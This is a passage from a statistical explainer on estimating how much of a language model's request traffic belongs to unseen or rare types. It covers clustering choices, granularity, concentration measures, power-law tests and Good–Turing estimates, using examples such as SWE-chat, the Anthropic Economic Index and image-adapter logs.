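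The result was 20 clusters containing 47.6% of the prompts. HDBSCAN labeled the other 52.4%, or 32,835 prompts, as noise. These prompts were not necessarily one of a kind, because a type needed at least 520 prompts, about 0.8% of the total, to form a cluster. If 400 developers had asked the coding agent for release notes in nearly the same words, HDBSCAN could have labeled all 400 requests as noise.

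Baumann and colleagues attribute the noise to the diversity of the prompts. Diversity may explain some of it, but the minimum cluster size makes it impossible to tell how much. Some clusters also don't represent a general kind of task. In a cluster about problems with version-control records, 61% of the prompts came from the project that develops the logging tool. A single project dominated at least two other clusters.

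The smallest of the 20 clusters has 534 prompts, so any singletons must be in the noise. An analyst therefore has to decide what the noise is before estimating the unseen mass.

| Treatment of the noise in SWE-chat | Types | Prompts counted | Singletons | Estimated unseen mass |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One large type | 21 | about 62,700 | 0 | 0% |
| Missing data, left out | 20 | about 29,800 | 0 | 0%, for the clustered prompts only |
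| Each prompt its own type | 32,855 | about 62,700 | 32,835 | 52.4% |

The two zeros mean different things. Treating the noise as one type assumes that 32,835 miscellaneous prompts are all the same kind of situation, which is clearly false. If the noise is left out, the result doesn't cover those prompts, which are more than half of the data. If we accept the 20 clusters as they are, the estimate for all the prompts could be anywhere from 0% to 52.4%.

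The three treatments give three different estimates when the grouped requests include singletons. Suppose the example log had another 2,000 requests that the grouping rule couldn't place. If they count as one type, the estimated unseen mass is 1,500 out of 12,000, or 12.5%. If the analyst leaves them out, it is still 15%. If each counts as a singleton, it is 3,500 out of 12,000, or 29.2%.

It is better to check what the noise contains. The analyst can cluster it again with a much smaller minimum cluster size, or apply a distance threshold to it, and have people read a random sample. If most of the sampled requests have close matches elsewhere in the noise, the figure for singletons is much too high. Until someone has done this, it is more honest to report a range.

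### Coarse and fine groupings of the same data

A distance threshold avoids the noise problem, but its value can determine the answer. In *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026) grouped the same instruction fragments, such as "no filler words", at two thresholds and estimated the unseen mass for each. They gathered these fragments for a method that improves prompts automatically, so the data are not user prompts. The statistical problem is the same, because they wanted to know how many useful fragments they had yet to find.

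The researchers drew three samples of 60 fragments for each of five benchmarks and grouped the fragments by Jaccard similarity, which is the number of distinct words two texts share divided by the number of distinct words that appear in either. For example, "No filler words" and "cut all filler words" share two of five distinct words, so their similarity is 0.4. The coarse grouping, which required a similarity of at least 0.25, would put them in the same group, but the fine grouping, which required at least 0.5, would not.

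Under the fine grouping, nearly every fragment was its own type, and the estimated unseen mass stayed close to 100%. Under the coarse grouping, fragments repeated often enough to suggest a limited supply. Chao1, which estimates the total number of types from f1 and f2, gave about 191 for HoVer, a fact-checking benchmark, and about 550 for IFBench, which tests how well models follow instructions. The fragments were the same in both groupings, so granularity alone made the supply look either unlimited or nearly exhausted. Blind-spot mass in Pal and colleagues' sensor data also rose as the categories became finer, though the effect was milder.

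Spangher and colleagues describe their novelty figures as upper bounds because word overlap fails to match paraphrases. For example, "be concise" shares no words with "no filler words" and would count as a new type at either threshold. But word overlap can also merge requests that differ in meaning. "Use filler words" and "no filler words" ask for opposite things, yet they share two of four distinct words and would be merged even under the fine grouping. These mergers lower the estimate, so the true novelty could be higher than the reported figure, especially under the coarse grouping.

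The coarse results for HoVer and IFBench still differed by almost a factor of three under the same rule. This suggests that comparing two request logs grouped by the same rule can be informative, even when neither log's figure means much on its own. For example, a company could learn that its medical product receives more unusual requests than its coding product without settling how many kinds of request either one receives.

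### Choosing a granularity

How finely to divide requests into types depends on the purpose, so an algorithm can't determine it. For claims about rules and training, it is reasonable to say that two requests share a type if the same rule or behavior should settle both. A birthday poem for a sister and one for a boss probably share a type. "My keys are locked in the car" and "my keys and my baby are locked in the car" do not, although they differ by only a few words.

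Two requests can belong to the same type for one purpose but not for another. Suppose a tenant in Berlin and a tenant in Houston each ask whether their landlord may keep their deposit. Someone writing rules about how a model should give legal information could group these requests together, but someone building a test of legal accuracy would need to separate them because the law differs between the two cities.

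The analyst groups together requests that the same rule should settle, whether or not that rule exists yet. If they sorted requests by the chapters of the current rulebook instead, every request would end up in some chapter, and they could never find a gap in the rulebook.

#### Have people judge pairs

People can apply this criterion to pairs of requests without knowing which clusters the requests came from. Judging random pairs would waste their time, because well under 1% of random pairs in the example log share a type and almost every answer would be "different". Many of the pairs should instead come from the same type and from neighboring types, where the algorithm is most likely to be wrong. The analyst should record each pair's probability of being sampled, so that the analyst can weight the results to represent the whole log.

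The singletons need a separate check because the estimate of unseen mass depends on them. For each of 200 randomly chosen singletons, the judges see the ten closest requests in the log and decide whether any belongs to the same type. If they find a match for 60 of the 200, then about 30% of the example log's 1,500 singletons aren't really singletons, which leaves about 1,050.

The judges should also check requests in larger types, comparing a request with the other members of its type and deciding whether it belongs with any of them. If 4% of the 8,500 requests in larger types belong with no other member, and a search of the rest of the log finds no match for them either, that adds 340 singletons, bringing the corrected total to 1,390 and the estimated unseen mass to 13.9%. The two kinds of error mostly cancel out here, but there is no reason to expect that in general. The correction also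 misses any match that the embedding model places too far away for the judges to see.

At least two people should judge the same pairs independently, because disagreement shows how vague the criterion is. For SWE-chat, two annotators first refined their definitions on ten prompts and then labeled another 90 separately. They agreed on the purpose of 68 of the 90 prompts, or 76%. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.71. They then discussed their disagreements and settled on a final label for each prompt. The language model that Baumann and colleagues chose to label the full dataset matched 76% of those final labels.

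That level of error may be acceptable for a chart of common purposes, but it is a serious problem for singletons, since a wrong label can easily create or hide one. An analyst who uses a language model to judge pairs should measure its errors on rare requests separately. If people can't agree whether two requests share a type, the criterion needs to be more specific, and more computation won't help.

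#### Repeat the clustering

The analyst should run the pipeline several times with different random seeds, because both k-means and UMAP normally involve random choices. At least one run should use a different embedding model. Agreement between Clio and the SWE-chat pipeline, for instance, would be weaker evidence than it seems, because both use all-mpnet-base-v2 and would share its errors. If the pipeline summarizes requests, another run should use a different summarizing question or embed the requests directly.

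Common measures of agreement between two clusterings count the pairs of requests that both group together or both separate. Large types contribute most of the pairs grouped together, so two runs can score high and still disagree about nearly every singleton. It is more useful to compare f1, f2 and the estimated unseen mass across runs, and to check whether the same requests are singletons each time. If one run gives an unseen mass of 9% and another gives 22%, the analyst should report that spread next to the sampling error, which doesn't include it.

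To measure novelty in later traffic, the analyst should also keep the grouping rule fixed. Clustering old and new requests together can redraw the boundaries between types, so that a type looks new only because the algorithm split an old one. The analyst should finalize the threshold and the written criterion before anyone calculates the novelty rate, to avoid the temptation to adjust them until the result looks right.

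#### Report several granularities

Even a carefully chosen granularity is one of several defensible options, so the analyst should publish the same measurements for a coarser and a finer grouping. Each grouping should come with an example of two requests it separates and two it merges. The results for the example log might look like this, with invented figures for the coarse and fine rows.

| Grouping of the example log | Types | Singletons | Share of the ten largest types | Estimated unseen mass |
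| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coarse: the same general task | 300 | 60 | 45% | 0.6% |
| Chosen: the same rule or behavior should settle both | 2,500 | 1,500 | 8% | 15% |
| Fine: nearly the same details | 7,000 | 6,000 | 3% | 60% |

With these results, the claim "most requests are of a kind we have never seen" would be true only under the fine grouping, where a poem for a sister and a poem for a boss might be different types. The claim "about one request in seven may need a behavior that the log has no example of" relies on the middle row, so it would depend on whether the judges' decisions about pairs support that grouping.

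## Measuring concentration and testing for a power law

An analyst can use counts of how often each type of request occurs to calculate how concentrated the traffic is and test whether the counts follow a power law. Most of these results depend mainly on the popular types, so they may be weak evidence for claims about requests that no rule covers, because those claims concern the rare types.

### The standard measures of concentration

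In the formulas below, n is the number of requests, S is the number of types, p is a type's share of the requests, and Σ means a sum over all the types.

The simplest measure is the top-ten share, the sum of the ten largest values of p. It is 8% in the example log and does not depend on how the less common types divide the rest of the traffic.

The Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality, can also measure how unevenly requests are spread across types. If S types are sorted from least to most common, x_i is the count of the type in position i, and n is the total number of requests, the coefficient is 2Σ(i × x_i)/(S × n) − (S + 1)/S. It is 0 when all types are equally common and approaches 1 when one type out of very many has nearly all the requests.

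Entropy is H = −Σ p ln p. It is highest, at ln S, when all types are equally common. A value such as 1.68 is hard for most readers to interpret, so it helps to convert it into an effective number of types, e^H, which is the number of equally common types that would have the same entropy.

Ecologists use a family of effective numbers called Hill numbers, which differ in how much weight they give to common types. The Hill number of order q is (Σ p^q)^(1/(1 − q)). At order 0 it is the number of types. At order 1 the formula would divide by zero, but its limit is e^H. At order 2 it is 1/Σp², where Σp² is the probability that two requests drawn at random belong to the same type.

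The log of 20 requests from the first section has counts of 7, 5, 3, 2, 1, 1 and 1. The second column gives the same measures after a filter deletes the requests about the coin, the parking fine and the parrot.

| Measure | All 20 requests | Without the three singletons |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of the top two types | 60% | 71% |
| Gini coefficient | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Number of types (order 0) | 7 | 4 |
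| Effective number, order 1 | 5.4 | 3.6 |
| Effective number, order 2 | 4.4 | 3.3 |

The filter made the log more concentrated by most of these measures, but more equal by the Gini coefficient. The Gini coefficient fell because the filter removed the singletons, which were the types with the lowest counts. Gini coefficients from two logs are therefore hard to compare if only one company removed rare types before publishing.

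Rare types affect order 0 most, order 1 less, and order 2 hardly at all. The example log's effective number of types falls from 2,500 at order 0 to about 1,220 at order 1 and 670 at order 2, if we treat the types in each row of its table as equally common. The singletons contribute only 1% of Σp².

None of these measures includes types that are missing from the log. In two more invented distributions, traffic C and traffic D, 500 equally common types share 85% of the traffic. The remaining 15% is shared by another 15,000 equally rare types in C and 1.5 million in D.

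| | Traffic C | Traffic D |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Top-ten share | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| Gini coefficient | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| Number of types (order 0) | 15,500 | 1,500,500 |
| Effective number, order 1 | 1,271 | 2,536 |
| Effective number, order 2 | 691 | 692 |
| Types expected in a log of 10,000 requests | about 1,930 | about 2,000 |

Traffic D has almost a hundred times as many types, which matters to anyone trying to list them all. The order 2 value barely changes, and the order 1 value only doubles. The order 0 value would show the full difference, but calculating it requires knowing the full distribution. Samples of 10,000 requests from each would contain nearly the same number of types.

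### The Anthropic Economic Index

Anthropic's Economic Index has several times reported the share of Claude's traffic that goes to the ten most common tasks. The tasks come from O*NET, a US database that describes what people do in each occupation. *Economic primitives* (Anthropic, January 2026) gave figures up to November 2025, and *Learning curves* (Anthropic, March 2026) added figures for February.

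| Sample | Claude.ai | API |
| --- | --- | --- |
| January 2025 | 21% | not tracked |
| August 2025 | 23% | 28% |
| November 2025 | 24% | 32% |
| February 2026 | 19% | 33% |

The most common task in November, modifying software to correct errors, accounted for 6% of Claude.ai conversations and about a tenth of API records. The Claude.ai sample contained more than 3,000 different tasks, and three-quarters of the conversations involved tasks outside the top ten.

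The February figures come from a million conversations on each platform, so random error is around a tenth of a percentage point, far too small to explain the drop on Claude.ai. But each sample covers only about a week, so some of the drop may be seasonal. Between the two samples, coursework fell from 19% to 12% of Claude.ai conversations, which Anthropic attributes partly to winter break. Personal use rose from 35% to 42% as more casual users signed up. Programmers also moved work from the chat site to Claude Code, whose requests arrive through the API.

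Traffic on Claude.ai became less concentrated, mainly because people spread their requests more evenly over tasks seen before. Almost all the tasks in the February sample had appeared in an earlier one, and Anthropic found far fewer new tasks than in its previous report. This is weak evidence that few new situations arose, since a fixed taxonomy like O*NET can classify new situations under existing tasks.

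The top-ten share also depends on how broad the group is. It was 20.7% among people who had signed up at least six months earlier and 22.2% among newer users, both higher than the 19% for Claude.ai as a whole. Part of the reason may be arithmetic, because each group has its own top ten. The combined share can't exceed the weighted average of the groups' separate shares, and it is lower if their top tens differ. A company's top-ten share could therefore fall just because it entered a new country.

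#### Splitting a job into smaller calls

The API figure has a different problem, because Claude Code splits a job such as fixing a bug into many smaller calls to the model, and Anthropic's system labels these as separate tasks. According to Anthropic, this spread coding over many task categories and kept the API's top-ten share roughly flat even though coding grew.

The effect can go in either direction. Suppose 100 people each send one job. Forty want a bug fixed, and the other 60 each want something different. An agent splits every bug fix into five calls, such as reading an error message or writing a test.

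| How the log records the 40 bug fixes | Records in the log | Top-ten share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One record per job | 100 | 49% |
| Five calls per job, always with the same five labels | 260 | 79% |
| Five calls per job, spread evenly over 40 labels | 260 | 19% |

The same 100 people want the same things in every row. A change in the API's top-ten share could come from the customers, the agent's design, or the labels. The analyst should count jobs to measure what people want.

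Anthropic's next report does not give a top-ten share in its main text. A new figure would not be directly comparable with the old ones anyway, because Anthropic switched to continuous sampling and the report combines chat with Cowork, another Claude product. Anthropic's web page for the index lists its last update as June 26, 2026.

### A power law and its three exponents

A power law describes the whole popularity curve with one exponent, whereas a top-ten share describes only one point on it. If the power law held exactly, an analyst could measure the common types and calculate how many rare ones exist, which makes it attractive for claims about the long tail.

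The same power law has three forms. In the rank form, Zipf's law, the probability of the type of rank r is proportional to r^(−z). In the count form, the number of types that occur exactly k times is proportional to k^(−a). In the growth form, Heaps' law, the number of distinct types in n requests is proportional to n^b.

The other two forms follow from the rank form when z is greater than 1. If probability falls as r^(−z), the number of types with a probability above p is proportional to p^(−1/z). Types that occur at least k times in n requests are roughly those with a probability above k/n, so their number is proportional to k^(−1/z). The number that occur exactly k times falls one power faster, as k^(−(1 + 1/z)). The growth form follows because n requests will usually include the types with a probability above 1/n, and the number of those is roughly proportional to n^(1/z).

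| Exponent | Conversion | Value when b = 0.6 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Growth, b | b = 1/z | 0.6 |
| Count, a | a = 1 + 1/z = 1 + b | 1.6 |
| Rank, z | z = 1/b | about 1.67 |

The conversions hold for large samples. In *Statistical laws and linguistics differ in naturalistic video and fictional conversations*, Fehr, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) studied how vocabulary grows in video calls and film dialogue, and they note that the link between the rank and growth exponents is not simple in finite texts. The conversions also fail when z is 1 or less. Cao and colleagues measured a rank exponent of about 1 for word frequencies in Wikipedia, which is right at that limit.

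Papers often write α for both the rank exponent and the count exponent, and confusing them can cause serious errors. For α = 1.2, ten times as much traffic brings 6.8 times as many types if α is the rank exponent (growth exponent 0.83), but only 1.6 times as many if it is the count exponent (growth exponent 0.2).

#### The exponents of the example log

The accumulation curve of the example log suggests a growth exponent of 0.6. The slope of the curve is the chance that the next request is of a new type, which is about f1/n, the number of types seen exactly once divided by the number of requests. If the number of distinct types, S, grows in proportion to n^b, the slope is also b × S/n. Setting the two equal gives b = f1/S = 1,500/2,500 = 0.6.

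If probabilities in the tail follow a power law with this exponent, the expected number of types seen twice is S × b(1 − b)/2 = 300, and the expected number seen three times is S × b(1 − b)(2 − b)/6 = 140. The log has exactly these counts because it is an invented example whose rare types follow the law.

The log's popular types don't follow the power law. If they did, with a rank exponent of 1.67 from the first rank down, the ten most common types would hold 85% of the traffic, and 10,000 requests would contain only about 355 types. In the log, the top ten hold 8%, and there are 2,500 types. An analyst who looked only at the popular types would conclude that the power law fails, although it holds perfectly among the rare ones. A power law can also hold among the popular types and fail among the rare ones.

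### Why a straight line on a log-log plot misleads

A power law is a straight line on logarithmic axes, so many analysts plot the counts that way, fit a line by least squares, and report the slope as the exponent. They often cite R², the share of the variation that the line accounts for, as evidence that the power law fits.

In the example log, a line through the first three points, f1, f2 and f3, has a slope of −2.18 and an R² of 0.997. An R² that high would reassure many readers, although three points are easy to fit. But a count exponent of 2.18 implies a growth exponent of 1.18, under which a large enough log would contain more types than requests, which is impossible.

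The slope is wrong because the k^(−a) form holds only for fairly large counts. A type with an expected count of 200 will occur about 200 times, so its count is a good estimate of its popularity. But a type with an expected count of 0.5 may be absent, or occur once or twice, by chance. This noise makes the low end of the histogram steeper than the underlying law.

The far right of a histogram of counts causes problems too. Each point there represents one very popular type, and no type has the counts between these points. A logarithmic axis can't show a zero, so the fit excludes these gaps. Least squares also gives a point that represents one type the same weight as a point that represents 1,500 types.

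A plot by rank avoids the gaps, but it slopes downward for any data because the analyst has sorted the types by popularity. Sorting also keeps neighboring points close together, so R² is high for almost any skewed distribution. One example is the lognormal, in which the logarithm of popularity follows a bell curve. Its rank plot bends, but if the bell curve is wide, the bend can be too slight to notice over a limited range.

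Choosing the range by eye makes it even easier to find a straight stretch. Fehr and colleagues chose their range this way and then used least squares. They state that they assume a power law and put little emphasis on how well it fits, because they wanted to compare how quickly new words appear in different parts of speech. A slope is reasonable for that comparison, but it would not be enough to support a claim about how many new types a larger log would contain.

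### The Clauset–Shalizi–Newman procedure

Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2009) give a better procedure in *Power-law distributions in empirical data*. It takes one count per type and has four steps.

1. Choose a lower cutoff, x_min, and estimate the count exponent from the types at or above it. The method is maximum likelihood, which finds the exponent that makes the observed counts most probable. For whole-number counts, a good approximation is a = 1 + m/Σ ln(x/(x_min − 0.5)), where x is a type's count and m is the number of types at or above the cutoff. Five types with counts of 20, 25, 40, 80 and 300, and a cutoff of 20, give a = 1.97. The approximation is poor for cutoffs below about six, where a computer has to search for the best exponent.
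2. Repeat this for every possible cutoff. For each one, calculate the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, which is the largest gap between the cumulative distribution of the counts and that of the fitted law. Keep the cutoff with the smallest distance.
3. Test whether the remaining distance is larger than chance would produce. A computer generates thousands of artificial datasets that follow the fitted law above the cutoff and resemble the real counts below it. It then repeats the first two steps on each. The p-value is the share of artificial datasets whose distance is at least as large as the real one.
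4. Compare the power law with other shapes, such as a lognormal or a truncated power law, which falls off faster than a pure power law at the highest counts. The comparison uses the ratio of the likelihoods, with a further test of whether the ratio is large enough to favor either shape.

Clauset and colleagues reject the power law when p is 0.1 or less. A higher p-value means only that the data are compatible with a power law. When few types lie above the cutoff, the data are usually compatible with several other distributions too, which is why the fourth step matters. Clauset and colleagues examined 24 datasets and considered the case for a power law truly convincing only for word frequencies.

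The standard error of the exponent is about (a − 1)/√m. For the five counts above it is 0.44, so the true exponent could easily be 1.5 or 2.5. The formula treats the types as independent observations and does not include uncertainty about the cutoff, the grouping, or drift.

In request logs, chance distorts the lowest counts, so a test with a cutoff of one can reject a power law even when the true probabilities follow it exactly. Raising the cutoff avoids this but excludes requests that appear only once.

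### Adapters for image generation

*Co-occurrence Patterns of LoRA Adapters in Production Diffusion Model Inference Services* (Zhang, Liao and colleagues, 2026) applies this kind of test to 24 days of production traffic from Alibaba's commercial image-generation service in late 2024. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that customizes an image model, for example to draw in a particular style. Of 68,195 processing records, 15,202 used at least one adapter. Those records contain 16,709 uses of 874 adapters.

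Every adapter has its own identifier, so the researchers could count types without clustering. But these types carry less information about the situations behind the requests. For example, one person may use a watercolor adapter for a wedding invitation, and another may use the same adapter for a forged painting.

Adapter use was highly concentrated. The five most popular adapters accounted for 19.7% of uses, and the top 5% accounted for 53.5%. The most popular adapter had 1,321 uses, while the median adapter had five. The Gini coefficient was 0.749, with a 95% interval from 0.697 to 0.789.

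Zhang and colleagues fitted a straight line to a log-log plot of uses against rank and found a slope of 1.30, which they treat only as a description. They then fitted a power law to the counts by maximum likelihood. Over all 874 adapters, the count exponent was 1.56 and the p-value was 0.003, so they rejected a pure power law. For the 154 adapters with at least 20 uses, the exponent was 2.04 and the p-value was 0.40, so a power law was compatible with the data.

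After conversion, the three fits imply different rank exponents: 1.30 from the line, 1.79 from the fit to all adapters, and 0.96 from the fit to the popular ones. They would agree if one power law governed all the adapters. Sampling error does not explain the disagreement between the two maximum-likelihood fits, because their count exponents differ by almost 0.5 and their standard errors, by the formula above, are about 0.02 and 0.08.

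Zhang and colleagues report the numbers of adapters at different levels of use for another part of their analysis. These counts show where the power law stops fitting. Under a power law, the number of types with at least k uses is roughly proportional to k^(−(a − 1)), so the counts at any two levels of use give an estimate of a.

| Minimum uses | Adapters | Count exponent implied by the change from the row above |
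| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 874 | |
| 5 | 463 | 1.39 |
| 10 | 274 | 1.76 |
| 20 | 154 | 1.83 |
| 50 | 63 | 1.98 |

The exponent rises at every step, as it would for a lognormal distribution. Chance variation in the low counts can't explain this, because it would make the curve steeper among rarely used adapters, and the curve is flatter there.

Only the 154 most popular adapters therefore pass the test, and the statement "adapter use follows a power law with exponent 2.04" would describe only them. The other 720, 82% of the total, fall below the cutoff of 20 uses and include every adapter used only once. Neither 2.04 nor the rejected exponent of 1.56 is a sound basis for forecasting how the number of distinct adapters grows with traffic. Applied to the rest of the data, 2.04 would suggest almost proportional growth, while 1.56 would suggest that ten times the traffic brings 3.6 times as many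 adapters.

Zhang and colleagues want to know which adapters a server should keep in memory. Keeping the popular ones there and loading the others on demand makes sense whether the curve is a power law or a lognormal. The exact shape would matter to someone preparing for adapters that no customer has used yet, because those lie at the end of the curve where the power law did not fit.

Shifts in popularity over time could also have bent the curve. A count over 24 days may combine several distributions, and a mixture of power laws need not be a power law. In the same service, about half of the ten most requested base models (the full models that adapters modify) had dropped out of the top ten 12 hours later. The files with adapter identifiers have no timestamps, so the researchers could not measure how quickly the popularity of adapters changed.

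### Search queries

Requests to a language model are more like search queries than adapters, and the evidence for a power law is stronger for search queries. Petersen, Simonsen and Lioma (2016), in *Power Law Distributions in Information Retrieval*, compared the power law with 15 other distributions on 28 datasets. The power law was the best approximation for query frequency. It did much worse on other data that researchers had long assumed to follow it. It was the best fit for only five of 24 sets of word frequencies, and other distributions fitted document length and query length better.

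This makes a power law a sensible first guess for short, repeated queries. But the best of 16 candidates can still fit poorly in the part of the data that matters. Studies of search logs also usually count identical strings. Thousands of people type the same bank's name into a search engine, but two people who ask a chatbot to reply to a difficult landlord will hardly ever use the same words. The exponent for chatbot requests would therefore depend partly on the rule for deciding which requests count as the same.

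### Popularity in papers on caching

Power-law exponents for language-model requests appear in papers on caching, which means storing an answer and reusing it when a similar request arrives. Caching saves more money when requests repeat, so designers need to estimate how popularity is distributed across requests.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) state in *Category-Aware Semantic Caching for Heterogeneous LLM Workloads* that queries about code and documentation follow a power law with an exponent of about 1.2, and that the top 10% of queries account for 45% of traffic. They describe conversational queries as uniformly distributed, with very little repetition. They took the exponent from earlier work, citing a 1999 paper on web caching and a 2006 paper on generating queries to test databases, and they show no fit to language-model requests.

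The exponent of 1.2 and the 45% share are also hard to reconcile. With 1,000 distinct queries and a rank exponent of 1.2, the top 10% of queries would account for 83% of traffic. A 45% share would require an exponent of about 0.7, which is closer to the exponents below 1 that Breslau and colleagues reported for web page requests. If 1.2 is instead a count exponent, the mismatch is worse, because the matching rank exponent would be 5 and a single query would account for nearly all the traffic.

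The difference affects claims about the tail. With a rank exponent of 1.2, growth in the number of distinct queries slows as traffic increases. With an exponent of 0.7, the law has to stop at some rank, because the probabilities of an unlimited supply of queries would add up to infinity. An analyst who copied 1.2 into a forecast would be relying on web pages and database tests for a strong assumption about rare requests.

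A cache can work without a known popularity law. In *Continuous Semantic Caching for Low-Cost LLM Serving*, Atalar, Liu and colleagues (2026) treat the query distribution as unknown in their theory. They divide the embedding space into regions and estimate each region's share of queries from the fraction of past queries that fell into it.

Their error bound shows that observed frequencies are a good guide to the shares of a few large regions, but it guarantees little about thousands of small ones. With m regions and n queries, the absolute errors in the estimated shares add up to at most √(2m ln(2/δ)/n), with a probability of at least 1 − δ. For 20 regions and 10,000 queries, the bound at 95% confidence is 0.12. For the same number of queries and 2,500 regions, as many as the example log has types, it is 1.36, while the largest possible total error is 2.

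## Estimating the chance that the next request is of an unseen type

A log of 10,000 requests can give a good estimate of the combined probability of all the types absent from it, even though it is too small to estimate the individual shares of thousands of types precisely. The analyst doesn't need to know how many types are absent. Statisticians make the estimate by checking requests in the log against the rest of the log.

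### Leaving out one request at a time

An analyst can remove one request from the first section's log of 20, treat the other 19 as the whole log, and check whether any of them is of the same type. A Python bug has six matches and a translated menu has one, but the old coin has none. Repeating this for every request shows that three of the 20 (the coin, the parking fine and the parrot), or 15%, would have been of a new type.

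A request removed from the log is new to the rest exactly when its type occurs only once in the full log. The share of requests that would have been new is therefore f1/n, where f1 is the number of types that occur once and n is the number of requests. For the example log, this is 1,500/10,000, also 15%.

This is the Good–Turing estimate, which Alan Turing devised during the Second World War while working to break the Enigma cipher and I. J. Good published in 1953. Chang, Grabchak and Zhang (2025), in *Confidence Intervals Using Turing's Estimator*, recount that Turing had a simple demonstration of why it works, but Good forgot the details and published a different justification. The leave-one-out argument is close to such a demonstration. Feldman, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Probability Estimation of Data-Dependent Events*, prove that leaving one out gives accurate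 estimates whenever removing one observation barely changes the event. The set of unseen types meets this condition because removing one request adds at most one type to it.

Each check uses a log that is one request short, so the expected value of f1/n is exactly the expected unseen mass after n − 1 requests, as Mossel and Ohannessian point out. The expected unseen mass after n requests is lower by about 2·f2/n², which is 0.0006 percentage points in the example log. *Partitioning the Sample Space for a More Precise Shannon Entropy Estimation* (2025) describes newer estimators that reduce this bias or search for the smallest squared error, but a log of 10,000 requests has almost no bias to remove.

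The quantity 2·f2/n² is more useful as a stopping rule, because it estimates how much one more request would reduce the unseen mass. In *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen*, Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues (2025) use this rate of decline to decide when to stop sampling a language model's answers to a question. An analyst who has grouped 10,000 requests by hand could decide whether to continue in the same way, knowing that another 100 would lower the unseen mass by only about 0.06 percentage points.

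### Two error bars

Two standard methods give very different error bars for the 15%. McAllester and Ortiz (2003), in *Concentration Inequalities for the Missing Mass and for Histogram Rule Error*, proved bounds that hold for every distribution. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, state the resulting guarantee explicitly. With a probability of at least 1 − γ, the estimate differs from the true unseen mass by no more than

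1/n + 2.42 × √(ln(4/γ)/n).

For 10,000 requests and 95% confidence, this is 5.1 percentage points, so the unseen mass of the example log lies between 9.9% and 20.1%.

The bound has three parts. The term 1/n covers the one-request difference between the estimate and its target. About 2.1 points cover chance variation in the unseen mass itself, which depends on which types happened to turn up. The remaining 3 points cover chance variation in the number of singletons. Replacing one request can change that number by up to two. For instance, it rises by two if the old request was one of only two of its type and the new request is the only one of its type. The bound allows for a log in which every request has this much influence. In real logs most requests have much less, since replacing one common Python bug with another doesn't change the number of singletons.

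Chang and colleagues review a narrower interval that uses the counts in the log. At 95% confidence it is

f1/n ± 1.96 × √(f1 + 2·f2)/n.

For the example log, the square root of 1,500 + 600 is about 45.8, which gives an interval of 0.9 percentage points either way, or 14.1% to 15.9%. The f1 term accounts for variation in the number of singletons, and the 2·f2 term for variation in the unseen mass. The interval is narrower because it reflects this log instead of the worst possible one, but it is approximate and works best when there are many singletons. Chang and colleagues drew 5,000 artificial samples at each of many sample sizes, from distributions with 100, 500 or 1,000 equally common types, and found that the interval generally contained the true value about as often as it should, or more often.

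This interval becomes unreliable when there are few singletons. In a log with no singletons and no types seen twice, it runs from zero to zero, as if a new type were impossible. Chang and colleagues switch to an interval based on the Poisson distribution when √(f1 + 2·f2) is below 2, where f1 and f2 are the numbers of types seen once and twice. They chose this cutoff because it worked well in simulations. With no singletons, the Poisson interval for a log of n requests runs from zero to about 3.7/n, or 0.037% for 10,000 requests.

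For the example log, the narrow interval reasonably describes the sampling error. The wide interval is for an analyst who needs a guarantee that holds whatever the shape of the distribution. Narrowing it to plus or minus one percentage point would take about 257,000 requests.

Both intervals assume independent requests from a fixed distribution. When 500 people send 20 requests each, the chance that a new user's request is of an unseen type can be 20.5%, as in the earlier calculation, which is outside even the wide interval. Neither interval includes uncertainty about the grouping, and changing the granularity moved the estimate from 0.6% to 60% in the earlier comparison. If nobody has checked the grouping rule, the margin in "15% ± 0.9" covers only the smallest of these errors.

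### Types seen too rarely to rely on

The leave-one-out argument extends to types with only one or two examples. A request whose type occurs r + 1 times has r companions left after its removal. There are (r + 1) × f(r+1) requests of this kind, so the combined probability of all types seen exactly r times is about

(r + 1) × f(r+1)/n.

For r = 0, this is the ordinary estimate. For r = 1, it is 2 × 300/10,000, or 6%, and for r = 2, it is 3 × 140/10,000, or 4.2%.

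| Times seen in the example log | Share of the log's requests | Estimated share of future requests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Never | 0% | 15% |
| Once | 15% | 6% |
| Twice | 6% | 4.2% |
| Three or more times | 79% | 74.8% |

The singletons make up 15% of the log but will probably account for only about 6% of later traffic. A selection effect makes them look more common than they are. Many are types with a probability of perhaps one in 50,000 that happened to appear in the log, and the row above covers the many similar types that did not.

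Adding rows gives the estimated probability that the next request belongs to a type seen fewer than k times. Types seen fewer than twice should account for 21% of future requests, and types seen fewer than three times for 25.2%. The estimate equals the share of the log's requests that belong to types seen between one and k times, so the analyst can calculate the 25.2% directly from the log as 15% + 6% + 4.2%.

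Yi (2026) proves in *Good–Turing for neighborhoods* that, in a sample of n requests, the worst-case mean squared error of the estimate for types seen exactly k times is of order √k/n when k is at most half of n. The estimates therefore stay usable well above k = 1. The error is of no worse order for a version that counts similar requests instead of identical types.

The method is less suitable for estimating the probability of one particular type. Dividing 6% by 1,500 gives the average singleton a probability of 0.004%, which is sensible. But if one popular type has 80 requests and no type has 81, the same formula gives that type a probability of zero. Users of the method avoid this by smoothing the counts or by switching to observed frequencies above some cutoff, and the results depend on the smoothing or cutoff they choose. *Besting Good–Turing* (Han, Niles-Weed and colleagues, 2025) avoids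 both choices by finding the distribution of popularities that makes the whole set of counts most probable. Its estimates beat Good–Turing's on English text and on surnames from the US census. But its formulation starts from a known list of possible types, and nobody has such a list for requests. An analyst who needs only the total probability of unseen or rarely seen types can keep the simpler formula.

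### Blind-spot mass in sensor and hospital data

Pal and colleagues' blind-spot mass is the same as this threshold quantity. They present it as a Good–Turing method but calculate every result from observed frequencies.

With observed frequencies, the figure for "fewer than five" is the share of observations in types seen one to four times. The Good–Turing figure also includes types seen exactly five times. The whole curve based on observed frequencies is therefore off by one step. Its figure for "fewer than one" is always zero, and its figure for "fewer than two" is the Good–Turing estimate of the unseen mass.

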